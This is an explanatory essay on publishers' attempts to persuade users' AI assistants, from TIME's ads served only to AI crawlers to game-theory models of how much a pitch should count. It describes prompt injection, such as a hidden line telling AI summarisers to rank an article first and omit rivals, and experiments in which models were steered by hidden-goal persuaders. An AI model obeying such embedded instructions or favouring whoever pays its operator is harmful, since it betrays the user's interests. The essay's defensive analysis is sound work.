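# When publishers' AI agents try to persuade a user's personal assistant

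## Who is trying to persuade the assistant, and by what routes

A personal AI assistant is a program that finds, filters, chooses or buys things for one person. Most run on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. As people hand more of their reading, watching and shopping to these programs, publishers and advertisers have begun to address the program as well as the person. A magazine that once competed for readers' attention at the newsstand may now need an assistant to pick its article out of several hundred. A pitch is anything the publisher's side presents to the assistant to influence that choice, whether a claim, a flattering description or a deal. How much weight the assistant should give a pitch is an open question.

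### One morning briefing

Every morning Michelle Seo, a public relations consultant in San Diego, gets a briefing from Chattiana, her copy of Meta's assistant Muse. The briefing combines her agenda with topics from the newsletters she follows, and it links to the originals, according to *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED.

Seo is the user. Economists would call her the principal, the person whose interests an agent should serve. Meta is the operator, the company that runs the assistant and may earn money from others. Each newsletter has a publisher, who wants Seo to open the full piece and perhaps subscribe. Many publishers have advertisers, who pay to reach her once she opens it. There may also be a publisher's agent, software that communicates or negotiates on behalf of a content producer or its advertisers, though nothing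 in the account of Seo's routine suggests that one is involved.

These parties want different things from the same short summary. Suppose forty newsletter items compete for six places. The publisher of a dull item has as much reason to push it as the publisher of a good one, while Seo wants the six she would have picked if she had read all forty. Meta wants her to keep using the product, and an operator may want other things too, depending on who pays it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reports that Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and that Meta says it carries no advertising. Constantin adds that Meta also promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems, but that for now this is a policy the technology does not enforce.

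Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates for its user. It asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a second program called Sentinel must approve whatever goes out to the internet. These controls apply to actions, so they probably wouldn't stop the agent from putting a weak article at the top of a briefing.

### Publishers already write for machines

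Briefings like Seo's are now a product category. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse and Huxe both assemble a personal news summary from what they hold about a user, including calendar, email and interests, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* The article also cites the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, whose *Trends and Predictions 2026* reported that three quarters of news executives expected such apps to have a "large" or "very large" impact on publishers. These executives have businesses to protect, and their forecast does not measure how many readers use such apps today.

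Kunova (2026) reports in *What AI agents need from journalism* that fewer than four per cent of ChatGPT queries concern current events. Yet news publishers account for about a third of the citations in AI answers, according to an analysis Kunova quotes from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. For example, someone who asks about an area they might move to gets an answer that draws partly on local reporting. A publisher therefore has reason to try to persuade the assistant even when the user hasn't asked for news, and in those cases the user may never learn which newspapers the assistant chose between.

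Axios, a US news company, has gone furthest in building a product for AI models and agents. Axios Direct, announced in September 2026 for three kinds of customer, delivers the company's reporting as standardised feeds, with less narrative and more structured data than an ordinary article. Peterson (2026) reports in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* that the first feed is for investment firms and others that act on the information, who pay an annual fee based on the firm's size and the assets it manages. That feed was live by late October, and subscribers to Axios Pro Deals, a service on mergers and acquisitions that costs $2,499 a year for full access, could point their agents at it. Axios plans another feed next year for companies that train their own internal models. The feed that would matter to a reader like Seo would go straight to individual subscribers' agents,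 and it is still only planned.

Other publishers are doing simpler versions of the same thing. USA Today Co. is testing new formats for AI bots, hoping to attract licensing deals (Guaglione, 2026, *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*). People Inc., which publishes *People* magazine, is building feeds that give agents clean article text, bylines and publishing details. One of its executives complained that 90 per cent of an ordinary web page is "junk meant for a browser to read" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*).

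Most of this is content delivery, and clean text helps the assistant as much as the publisher. But the publisher decides what goes into the feed, and the presence or absence of a byline or publication date is evidence about an article's worth. Allison Murphy, Axios's chief operating officer, said "It isn't really AI as the audience" and described AI as a tool for reaching the audience. TIME magazine, by contrast, has advertisements meant for AI agents.

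### Pages, messages and offers

A pitch can reach the assistant as words on a page, as a message from another agent, or as an offer of money or access.

The text on a publisher's page is one route to the assistant, and it is in daily use. An assistant that searches the web reads headlines, summaries, blurbs and "most read" labels along with the article itself, and the publisher wrote all of them. Feeds such as Axios Direct are part of this route too. The publisher writes the same text for every assistant and cannot adjust its case to a particular one.

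Messages from another agent remove that limit, because a publisher's agent could ask what the user cares about and tailor its answer. The parts for such a conversation exist, but separately. On the publishers' side, Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* (2025) describes an agent that answers readers' questions from TIME's 102-year-old archive. Digiday's *Step by step, publishers are building toward an agent-led ad business* describes publishers' agents that sell advertising space by interpreting advertisers' requests for proposals and planning campaigns. The sponsored agents that OpenAI began testing in September 2026 talk to people who have clicked an advertisement in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. On the other side, Muse negotiates for the user.

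None of these products has a publisher's agent talk with a private reader's assistant about what to read. So far, that appears only in experiments. Other businesses may be ahead of publishers. In June 2026, Meta's WhatsApp Business introduced agents that answer a company's customers, and nothing obvious prevents a Muse user's assistant from encountering one while negotiating a bill. Such encounters could already be happening unreported.

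Experiments show that one language model can persuade another. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of conversations in which a model with a hidden goal tried to steer another model's decision. Of the 14 scenarios, roughly the closest to publishing has a sales representative trying to sell a nonprofit a premium subscription it does not need. The persuaders succeeded in 34.7 per cent of cases overall, with rates from under 10 per cent to over 90 depending on the scenario and the models. The researchers deliberately paired strong persuaders with weak targets, so an assistant as capable as the agent it faces might be persuaded less often.

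An offer is a benefit that depends on a choice, and it can go to the user or to the operator. Publishers routinely offer users free trials, discounts and subscriptions with extra access. Every, a US publisher of writing about technology, charges $288 a year, and its founder, Dan Shipper, sees that price as covering both the subscriber and the subscriber's agents. An assistant can weigh such a deal much as it would any other purchase. Offers that a publisher's agent makes up on the spot for one reader's assistant have so far appeared only in the laboratory.

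Payments for content mostly go from assistants' operators to publishers, and Pachal (2026) argues in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that these buyers set the price. A licence can influence an assistant's choice of sources without being a bribe, because an operator that has already paid for one publisher's archive has a reason to use it. Publishers can also attach conditions to access. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that CJR describes, lets them state which uses they allow, including what an AI system may summarise or cite, and what they want in return. AI companies may not honour such terms. CJR recalls that Wikipedia had a paid data service for years while AI companies scraped its pages instead.

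### Reasons, framing, tricks and commands

Pitches also differ in how they work. Wachowiak and colleagues take their definitions from El-Sayed and others, who define persuasion as any use of influence to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion uses reasons and sound arguments, while manipulation misrepresents facts and appeals to cognitive biases and mental shortcuts. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader tries to plant a false belief.

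Suppose a local newspaper's publisher wants a resident's morning briefing to include its 3,000-word investigation of water bills. The publisher would be using rational persuasion if it told the resident's assistant that the reporters obtained the utility's new price table, that bills in the resident's district go up in January, and that the table is in the fourth paragraph. The assistant can check each of these statements, and each is relevant to whether the resident would want the article.

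Framing means presenting the same relevant facts in a way that changes a choice. The publisher could report that nine in ten people who open the investigation finish it or, equivalently, that one in ten gives up. If the assistant would include the article in the briefing under only one of these wordings, the wording made the difference. Every pitch needs some wording, so framing alone isn't wrong, but it starts to become manipulation when the sender picks a phrase because it exploits a bias in the chooser. An assistant can test for this by restating the claim the other way round and checking whether it would still make the same choice.

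A false notice that the article goes behind a paywall at midnight would be manipulation in the strict sense. Manipulation can also be truthful. "Every other briefing in town leads with this" might be true, but it appeals to a herd instinct and gives the resident no reason of their own to read about water bills.

Prompt injection is text in outside content that the writer wants the assistant to obey as an instruction. A publisher might hide a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that summarises the page to put the article first and leave out rival coverage. The line gives no reason for doing so. Prompt injection can work because a language model takes in the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence from the page as if it came from the user.

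Some publishers now openly address instructions to agents, which makes the boundary less clear than that example suggests. CJR describes Skill.md, a file format from the AI company Anthropic, in which a publisher can tell agents to preserve its editorial tone, attribute quotations clearly or include citations. Another publisher, Every, prints prompts for readers to copy into their own AI tools. A reader who pastes in such a prompt has at least chosen to issue it. A publisher that uses a Skill.md file to ask for accurate quotation is making a reasonable request about its own work, and an assistant can honour it without harming the user. If the publisher used the same file to ask the assistant to recommend it ahead of its competitors, it would be trying to dictate the user's choice, even though it had posted the instruction openly.

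### How an article differs from a toaster

Most experiments on persuading machines use consumer goods, and content differs from goods in ways that affect what a pitch is worth.

Articles are what economists call experience goods, because their quality is hard to know before reading them. A toaster's quality is also somewhat hard to judge in advance, but a buyer can check its wattage, its price and a few thousand reviews of the same model. A newly published investigation has no reviews yet, so a human reader has to rely on the publisher's record and description. An assistant with the full text can read it in seconds, before the user spends any time on it, so the description adds little. The description matters more when the article is behind a paywall or when the assistant has only a film's trailer.

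Reading often takes more from the user in attention than in money. The publication Every recently ran an 8,000-word article, which takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. One of those a week comes to nearly 30 hours a year, so the $288 subscription works out at roughly $10 for each hour of reading. For anyone who values their free time at more than that, the time is worth more than the subscription fee. A free article takes only time, so an assistant that counts only money will treat every free article as a good deal. Wasted reading time also can't be refunded, whereas Meta says purchases through Muse can come with free returns.

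Unlike a photograph of a product, an excerpt from an article is part of what is being offered, so it shows directly how clearly the article reads and whether it names its sources. A passage the assistant chose is better evidence than one the publisher chose, because the publisher can pick the best parts. Even a fair sample cannot show that a quotation is genuine.

An assistant can also do without pitches altogether and match the text to the reader. Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, built personal agents that keep a list of the user's interests in plain language, each with a weight. A shared model turns interests and articles into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are close. An article's score is the weighted sum of its similarity to each interest:

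score(c) = w₁ · sim(d₁, c) + … + wₘ · sim(dₘ, c)

where c is the article, d₁ to dₘ are the interests and w₁ to wₘ their weights. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.7 on local government and 0.3 on basketball. The water investigation, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, scores 0.45. A match report with 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.31, and the investigation goes first. On historical data about news and books the system outperformed strong existing recommenders, and users could read and edit their own profiles.

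This kind of similarity measures what an article is about but not how good it is. The weights come from what users clicked on and what they skipped, and misleading headlines also get clicks. The design also leaves room for persuasion, because each content provider computes the vectors for its own catalogue and could submit vectors that describe a better article than the one it published. Li and colleagues did not test providers that did this.

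## How much a publisher's pitch should count: a worked example

An article can closely match a reader's interests and still be bad, and most pitches are about quality. How much a pitch should count depends on how likely the publisher's agent would have been to send the same pitch for a bad article, and on what the user stands to gain or lose. A small calculation can combine these two factors.

Suppose the resident from the water-bill example has room for one more item in the morning briefing. Both candidates sit behind paywalls, so the assistant can't simply read them and decide. Article A is the long investigation. Going by the newspaper's record, the assistant puts the chance that it is good at 0.3. A good investigation would be worth 10 to the resident and a bad one would cost 3, in dollars, say, with the price and the reading time already counted. Article B is a short weekly column that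 is reliably worth 1.5. The expected value of A is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−3) = 0.9

and so, with no pitch at all, B goes into the briefing. A overtakes B once the chance that it is good passes about 0.35.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a message arrives. It is easiest to apply in odds, where a probability of 0.3 becomes 3 to 7:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is if the article is good than if it is bad. A ratio of about 1.24 is enough to bring A level with B, so fairly weak evidence can decide this choice.

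### Praise that the agent would give to anything

The first pitch calls the investigation gripping and essential. The publisher's agent would write that about any article, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 3 to 7, and B stays in the briefing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every starting belief unchanged.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants something slightly different. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

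Suppose an article's worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The assistant gives the article prominence equal to its estimated worth, and the agent wants 0.1 more than the article deserves. The assistant can't believe an exact figure because the agent would inflate it. But the agent can credibly report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the assistant responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent whose article is worth 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. Agents with worse articles therefore prefer the low report, and agents with better ones prefer the high report. If the agent wants at least 0.25 extra, no such dividing line exists and the assistant learns nothing from the report.

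An agent paid by the click wants its article ranked first, however good or bad it is. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) lists a sender who always wants the same action among the cases where the receiver learns nothing from the sender's message in any equilibrium. A newspaper funded by subscriptions has a little more reason to be honest, because a resident who reads 3,000 dull words may cancel. If its agent reports that an article is probably not for this reader, the assistant should take that seriously.

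### Facts the assistant can check

In the second pitch, the agent says the reporters obtained the utility's new price table, and attaches it. Suppose agents can make this claim for 90 per cent of good investigations and 45 per cent of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that A is good rise to 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46. A's expected value is now 3.0, twice B's, so the assistant includes A.

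If the agent had produced no table, that would also have counted as evidence, and the probability would have dropped to about 0.07. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with the example of a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller gives no number, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised at least three. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport it.

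An assistant can apply this to anything a publisher must know and could easily prove. For example, if a publisher's feed dates most articles but leaves one undated, that article is probably old.

The argument needs two conditions that publishing often fails to meet. First, the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom's buyer can, but an assistant may not know that a price table exists. Second, disclosure must cost little. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can be an equilibrium exactly when what each sender has to reveal is worth at least the cost of revealing it. Only a large cost can therefore excuse silence. A local newspaper may leave out its corrections record because nobody has had time to build a machine-readable feed, and the assistant should hold that against it less than against a national publisher.

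Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into these two families, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Which one a pitch belongs to depends partly on whether the assistant checks its claims. If the assistant never opens the price table, agents for bad articles can claim to have one too, and the ratio falls back towards 1. Some claims are too vague to check at all, such as Grossman's example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world."

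### A review that the agent picked out

The third pitch is a five-star review from a reader. Suppose half the readers of a good article give it five stars, and a fifth of the readers of a bad article do. If the assistant drew the review at random, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. The probability that A is good rises to about 0.52, and A's expected value rises to 3.7.

Now suppose ten readers left reviews, independently of each other, and the agent chose which one to send. All the assistant learns is that at least one of the ten gave five stars, and that is likely either way:

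if A is good: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

if A is bad: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893

The ratio is only 1.12. The probability rises slightly to about 0.32, A is worth 1.2, and B should win. The review could be identical in both cases. A wins only if there were at most seven reviews to choose from, so the assistant needs to know how many there were. Milgrom assumed that the buyer knows this number, and mentioned the case where the buyer doesn't without exploring it.

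Milgrom worked out what happens when a buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact shown. A single five-star review doesn't limit how good the rest could be, because five stars is the maximum. But handpicked reviews can be good evidence if the assistant asks for enough of them. If it asks for the best three out of ten and all three have five stars, the likelihood ratio is about 2.9 and the probability rises to 0.56, which is higher than after a single review drawn at random.

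### A dollar for the user, a dollar for the operator

In the fourth pitch, the agent offers a discount worth 1 to the resident, which raises the value of A from 0.9 to 1.9. A wins fairly, because the resident is better off with it.

If the agent pays the same dollar to the assistant's operator, A is still worth 0.9 to the resident. If the assistant picks A anyway, the resident is 0.6 worse off, regardless of the law on payments to agents. Such payments may keep the operator's subscription cheap, but the resident gets that benefit whichever article goes into this morning's briefing, so it is no reason to choose A.

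Even an honest discount can be evidence that an article is weak. If publishers tend to discount articles they know to be weak, the offer lowers the chance that A is good, and once that chance falls below about 0.27, B is again the better choice despite the discount. A refund promise raises the chance that A is good, because it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. In Grossman's model, buyers who see less than a full warranty conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them about quality. But a warranty has to depend on something an outsider can establish. A newspaper could refund the fee if the price table turned out to be false, but it would struggle to refund every reader who claimed to be bored.

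The assistant can judge all four pitches by asking whether the user would want the choice to change if they knew how the message came about and who benefits.

### Honest evidence that the publisher designed

A publisher can pass this test and hide nothing, yet still leave the user no better off. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run, with the judge's full knowledge, and must report the result in full. The judge initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough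 to convict, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

The newspaper could do the same with a panel of test readers, by promising to publish the verdict on every investigation. The best panel for the newspaper is lenient and passes every good investigation and 81 per cent of the bad ones. A pass raises the probability that an investigation is good to 0.35, the point where A matches B. If the assistant breaks the tie in the newspaper's favour, A gets into the briefing about 87 per cent of the time, though only 30 per cent of investigations are good. The resident gets 1.5 on average, the same as from reading B every day. Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2009 working paper shows that this is typical, because a receiver who is still uncertain after the best-designed signal is effectively indifferent between two actions.

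The assistant can do better for the resident by raising its bar. If it takes A only when the probability reaches 0.5, the newspaper's best panel passes 43 per cent of bad investigations, the assistant takes A 60 per cent of the time, and the resident's average rises to 2.7. The assistant has to commit to this bar, because in a one-off case evidence that raised the probability to only 0.4 would be worth acting on. But a firm bar also means that a small newspaper that can't produce stronger evidence will lose places it deserves.

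### Rules fixed in advance, and rival agents

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask what rule a listener should announce before the speaker begins, when the listener can check only one thing. To apply this to the briefing, we can give each article a score for its reporting and a score for its relevance, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An article deserves a place if its two scores add up to at least 1. The publisher's agent knows both scores and always tries to get the article included.

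An assistant that ignores the agent can check the reporting score and accept any article that scores at least 0.5, but it will be wrong a quarter of the time. It does better if it lets the agent choose which score to reveal and accepts the article when that score is at least two thirds. It is then wrong one time in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule has a lower error rate. The rule still wrongly accepts an article with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 and wrongly rejects one with 0.6 on both. They also prove that the best rule is credible in their setting, meaning that the listener can't expect to do better by abandoning it after hearing the speaker.

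A random spot check is sometimes better. Suppose an article needs at least two of three qualities, and every combination of qualities is equally likely. The agent names two, and the assistant checks one of them at random. The assistant then makes mistakes in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that involves no random choice.

Such rules may still be needed when rival agents compete. Each agent has a reason to expose the others, but competition can also reduce what the receiver learns, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show in *Competition in Persuasion*. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 0.2 chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if the chance is above 0.5. If neither company lets patients find out whether its drug suits them, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If both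 do, each sells to 34 per cent. But neither company reveals anything, because one that reveals alone sells to only 20 per cent while its rival sells to 40, as patients who learn that the first drug won't work well for them switch to the second.

If each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works, the result changes, and full disclosure is an equilibrium. More generally, competition never leaves the receiver with less information than collusion would when each sender can supply alone any information that the senders could supply together. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that more competition tends to reveal more in a related model where each sender can run any test. An assistant choosing between newspapers should therefore let each agent comment on the other's articles. A rival might point out, for example,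 that the utility had published its price table months ago.

*Competition in Persuasion* also assumes that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages. That assumption is doubtful when forty agents are writing to an assistant that can process only a limited amount of text.

### When the assistant doesn't follow Bayes' rule

All these results assume a receiver that updates its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' theorem. Such a receiver loses nothing by listening, since it can ignore a useless message. Language models come close to this ideal in some tests and miss it in others. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models on evidence from a prosecution and a defence. They approximated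 Bayesian updating well but departed from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt told them to follow it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the match also gets worse over long interactions, which is a problem for an assistant if a publisher's agent can prolong the conversation.

A Bayesian's belief after seeing the evidence must equal, on average, the belief before it. In the second pitch, the claim arrives 58.5 per cent of the time and raises the probability to 0.46, and silence lowers it to 0.07 the rest of the time. The average is 0.3, the same as the starting probability. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will move, which should be impossible. An operator could run a similar check on its assistant. If the assistant's estimate of articles goes up on average,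 counting the times when no pitch arrives, it is giving publishers more credit than their evidence justifies.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how this weakness affects decisions. It tested six frontier models on three kinds of task, one of which was to choose the best deal among four real online listings while avoiding a scam. A second model sent them advice. When the adviser was told to mislead, the success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points across the three tasks, and by 46.1 points in the shopping task. Helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points on average. The shopping task had only ten problems, and an adviser told to mislead is a harsher test than a newspaper trying to attract a reader.

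When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to estimate the value of the advised action, the models reliably rated harmful actions below helpful ones, so a failure to judge the advice can't explain most of the losses. The researchers then built a program around the model that uses these ratings to keep a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness. The program weighs that estimate against the model's own ability before deciding whether to follow the advice. This helped models given bad advice perform as well as they had without it, while keeping most of the benefit of good advice.

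In the worked example, a small error is enough to make the assistant choose A. If it treats empty praise as having a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 1, the probability rises to 0.36. The resident then loses 0.6, and this can happen every morning because the agent can praise every article. Ignoring the praise loses no information, since its true ratio is 1. The safest course is to remove it before the model that makes the choice reads it.

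### Four policies

An assistant could treat every pitch the same way and ignore them all. No pitch could then persuade it, and an outsider could test whether it follows the policy by adding pitches and checking whether its choices change. It would lose nothing by ignoring the praise or the best-of-ten review, because B wins with or without them. But it would also ignore the price table, and considering that claim is worth about 0.88 to the resident per choice, averaged over the times when it arrives and the times when it doesn't. The assistant would miss the discount too. And if all assistants ignored pitches, publishers would have little reason to prepare evidence that assistants can check.

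The calculations above discount each pitch for its source, and with the right numbers no other method makes better use of a pitch. But those numbers are hard to get. An assistant could estimate the 0.9 and 0.45 from a publisher's past claims and from how the user rated the articles afterwards, but a new publisher has no such history. The figures will also change, because once price tables start to help articles get into briefings, publishers of weak investigations will obtain them too.

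The assistant could instead pass the pitch to the user with a label, such as "the newspaper's agent picked this review from ten". This makes most sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows. For example, a resident who is about to move house may not care about next year's water bills. It also suits offers that commit the user's money. But at 15 seconds each, reading the pitches for forty candidate articles would add ten minutes to a briefing meant to save time. Even with the label, the user may still misjudge how much a pitch should count.

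Bargaining can turn a poor pitch into a useful one. The assistant can ask for three reviews instead of one, the price table, or a lower price. A needs a discount of just over 0.6 to beat B. An agent that knows this will offer 0.61 and no more, so the assistant has good reason not to mention B's value. Bargaining also requires the longest conversation of the four policies, and every message gives the agent another chance to exploit errors in the assistant's updating.

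## TIME's advertisements for AI agents

On 28 July 2026, TIME began placing advertisements on pages that it sends only to AI systems. The first advertisers were Ally Bank, an online-only bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Their advertisements promote a bank and a certificate, but a film studio or a newspaper could use the same format to promote films or articles.

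### How TIME came to sell them

The advertisements grew out of an earlier service for brands. By March 2026 TIME was working with Mobian, an advertising technology company, to find out how AI systems describe a brand. Mobian studies the brand's own advertising to work out the intended message. It then enters up to 100 prompts into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity and records which pages the answers cite. TIME scores how well the answers match the brand's message and sells the brand articles and videos meant to bring the answers closer to it, according to Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering*. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means trying to get AI systems to mention or cite something.

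Mobian analysed 750 brands and found that 17 per cent of the citations were either factually wrong or out of line with the brand's positioning. That figure combines two different problems. Correcting a model's mistake about a bank's founding date helps both the user and the bank. But if the model truthfully describes the bank's savings rate as mediocre, the bank may want a different answer that wouldn't serve the user.

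In May, TIME started blocking AI bots by default, with exceptions for about 70 on an approved list. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that the list includes crawlers from social platforms and the automated systems that keep TIME's own site running, so not all of the approved bots are assistants. A company called ScalePost manages the bots, and those not on the list encounter a paywall.

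TIME then had TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI companies, convert its pages to markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. In Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web*, TollBit's chief executive said that markdown cuts the text a model has to process by about 90 per cent on average. The advertisements went into these pages a month later.

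### What a permitted crawler receives

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages, and it normally gives its name with each request. The page that TIME's servers send depends on that name. For *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested the same address under different names. When Lane used the Chrome browser's name, TIME sent 264 kilobytes of ordinary web page. For the names of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers, it sent a short markdown version of the article, which on some pages included an advertisement. It sent the page that people see for the names of Google's and Bing's search crawlers, and an error message for Meta's.

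Such tests are easy to get wrong. Schmalbach (2026) reported in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* that TIME refused two of OpenAI's crawlers. Lane found the same at first, but the refusals disappeared when Lane sent identical requests from a different program. TIME's servers had most likely detected that a script was posing as a crawler. In the corrected results, TIME sends the advertisements to crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes and crawlers that fetch a page while a user waits for an answer.

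An assistant can also miss the advertisements. Muse, for example, works through a browser, and if that browser identified itself as Chrome, TIME would probably send it the page for human readers.

About a quarter of the markdown pages that Lane fetched had an advertisement between the headline and the article. Ally's advertisement begins with a line identifying it as sponsored content. It then gives a short description of the bank, two tables of facts with a column for sources, some claims about the brand, seven questions with answers, and legal disclaimers. The questions are ones people might ask a chatbot, such as "Which banks offer early direct deposit?" Each answer names Ally first and is vague about its competitors. A marker shows where the advertisement ends.

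By the standard of the worked example, very little of this should change an assistant's choice. Ally "describes itself as the only bank built for life today", which any bank could write, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Its founding date, 2009, is easy to check but gives people little reason to open an account. Early direct deposit is checkable and useful to some people. The Project Management Institute claims in its advertisement that certified project managers earn 16 per cent more. That could be true even if the certificate raised nobody's pay, because experienced managers may be more likely to get certified.

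On pages that carried an advertisement, it made up between 41 and 70 per cent of the text. If an assistant uses the vector method described earlier and scores each page as a whole, the advertisement would make a report on wildfires look partly like a page about online banking. The report could then be left out of the briefing of someone who cares about wildfires. The assistant can avoid this by removing the advertisement before scoring the page.

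### What the advertiser pays for

TIME sells one advertisement per markdown page at an undisclosed premium price. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the brand supplies a brief, Mobian generates questions and answers from it, people review them as a PDF, and the client approves the result. An advertiser can choose pages by subject or date, or attach its message to one of the TIME100 lists, which attract a surge of bots when they come out.

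Every request for a page produces a new identification number, so TIME can count how often bots fetch the advertisement. But nobody guarantees that a fetched advertisement will influence an answer. For that to happen, a search system has to pick the advertisement's text in response to someone's question, and the model has to use it. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* describes what the advertiser buys as "a possibility".

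The ads are appealing because one AI system can reach many people. Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, told Digiday that changing ChatGPT's answers about a brand could do more than any single campaign. Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* reports that Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, cites data from Ally suggesting that people who arrive from AI products are more likely than others to become customers.

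Mobian measures results by asking AI search engines the questions in the advertisement and tracking how visible the brand is and how favourable and accurate the answers are. A rise in these scores wouldn't show that the advertisement caused it, because the AI company may have updated its model or the bank may have been in the news. Mobian could test whether the advertisements raise scores by preparing them for twenty brands, running ten chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' scores.

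As another kind of proof, Goodhart asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to open a TIME page and tell him whether they came across the advertisements. They did, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing* of August 2026. This shows that the text reaches the assistants when someone asks for that page, but it is little evidence of whether ChatGPT would mention Ally to a person who simply asked for a good bank.

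The same briefing reports that Promptwatch, a GEO company, analysed more than 1.6 million citations in AI answers and found that markdown didn't make a page more likely to be cited.

### More referrals than citations

In September, Howard said in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) that some TIME articles get more AI referrals (visits from people who followed a link in an AI product) than AI citations (answers that name the article as a source). Howard thinks this should be impossible unless the models keep what they scrape: "So clearly they're storing the information." He concludes that an advertisement shown to an agent may be worth more than one shown to a person, because the agent stores it.

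The inference doesn't work as stated, because storage can't explain why there are fewer citations than visits. Someone who arrives from ChatGPT has normally clicked a link to TIME in an answer, and that link is a citation whether the model fetched the article for that answer or used a stored copy. Storage could explain why there are fewer fetches than visits, since a search engine can save a page once and use it in thousands of answers. If TIME's tools estimate citations partly from fetches, the result may show only that AI search engines keep an index, as ordinary search engines do.

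A simpler explanation is that the tools miss most citations. TIME can count its own visitors, but the AI answers that cite it appear inside other companies' products. Another edition of Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes AI visibility tools as inconsistent and difficult to compare. *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) cites Pew research in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1 per cent of visits. At that rate, 1,000 citations would bring about ten visits, and referrals would exceed the number of citations counted only if the tools had missed more than 99 per cent of them. That seems unlikely for TIME as a whole, which reports tens of millions of AI citations a month, but it is quite plausible for a single article on a subject that the tools' questions didn't cover.

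Timing and sharing could add to the gap. A user may click a link in a conversation from last month, or send the link to five friends. Some of the visitors may be agents that TIME's software counts as people.

Even if AI companies store TIME's articles, they may cut out the advertisements before saving a page. TIME could test this by putting a true but obscure detail about Ally in the advertisement and nowhere else, taking the advertisement down after a week, and asking the models about the detail a month later. Asking with web search on and then off would show whether the detail was stored in a search index or in the model itself.

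### Perplexity's objection

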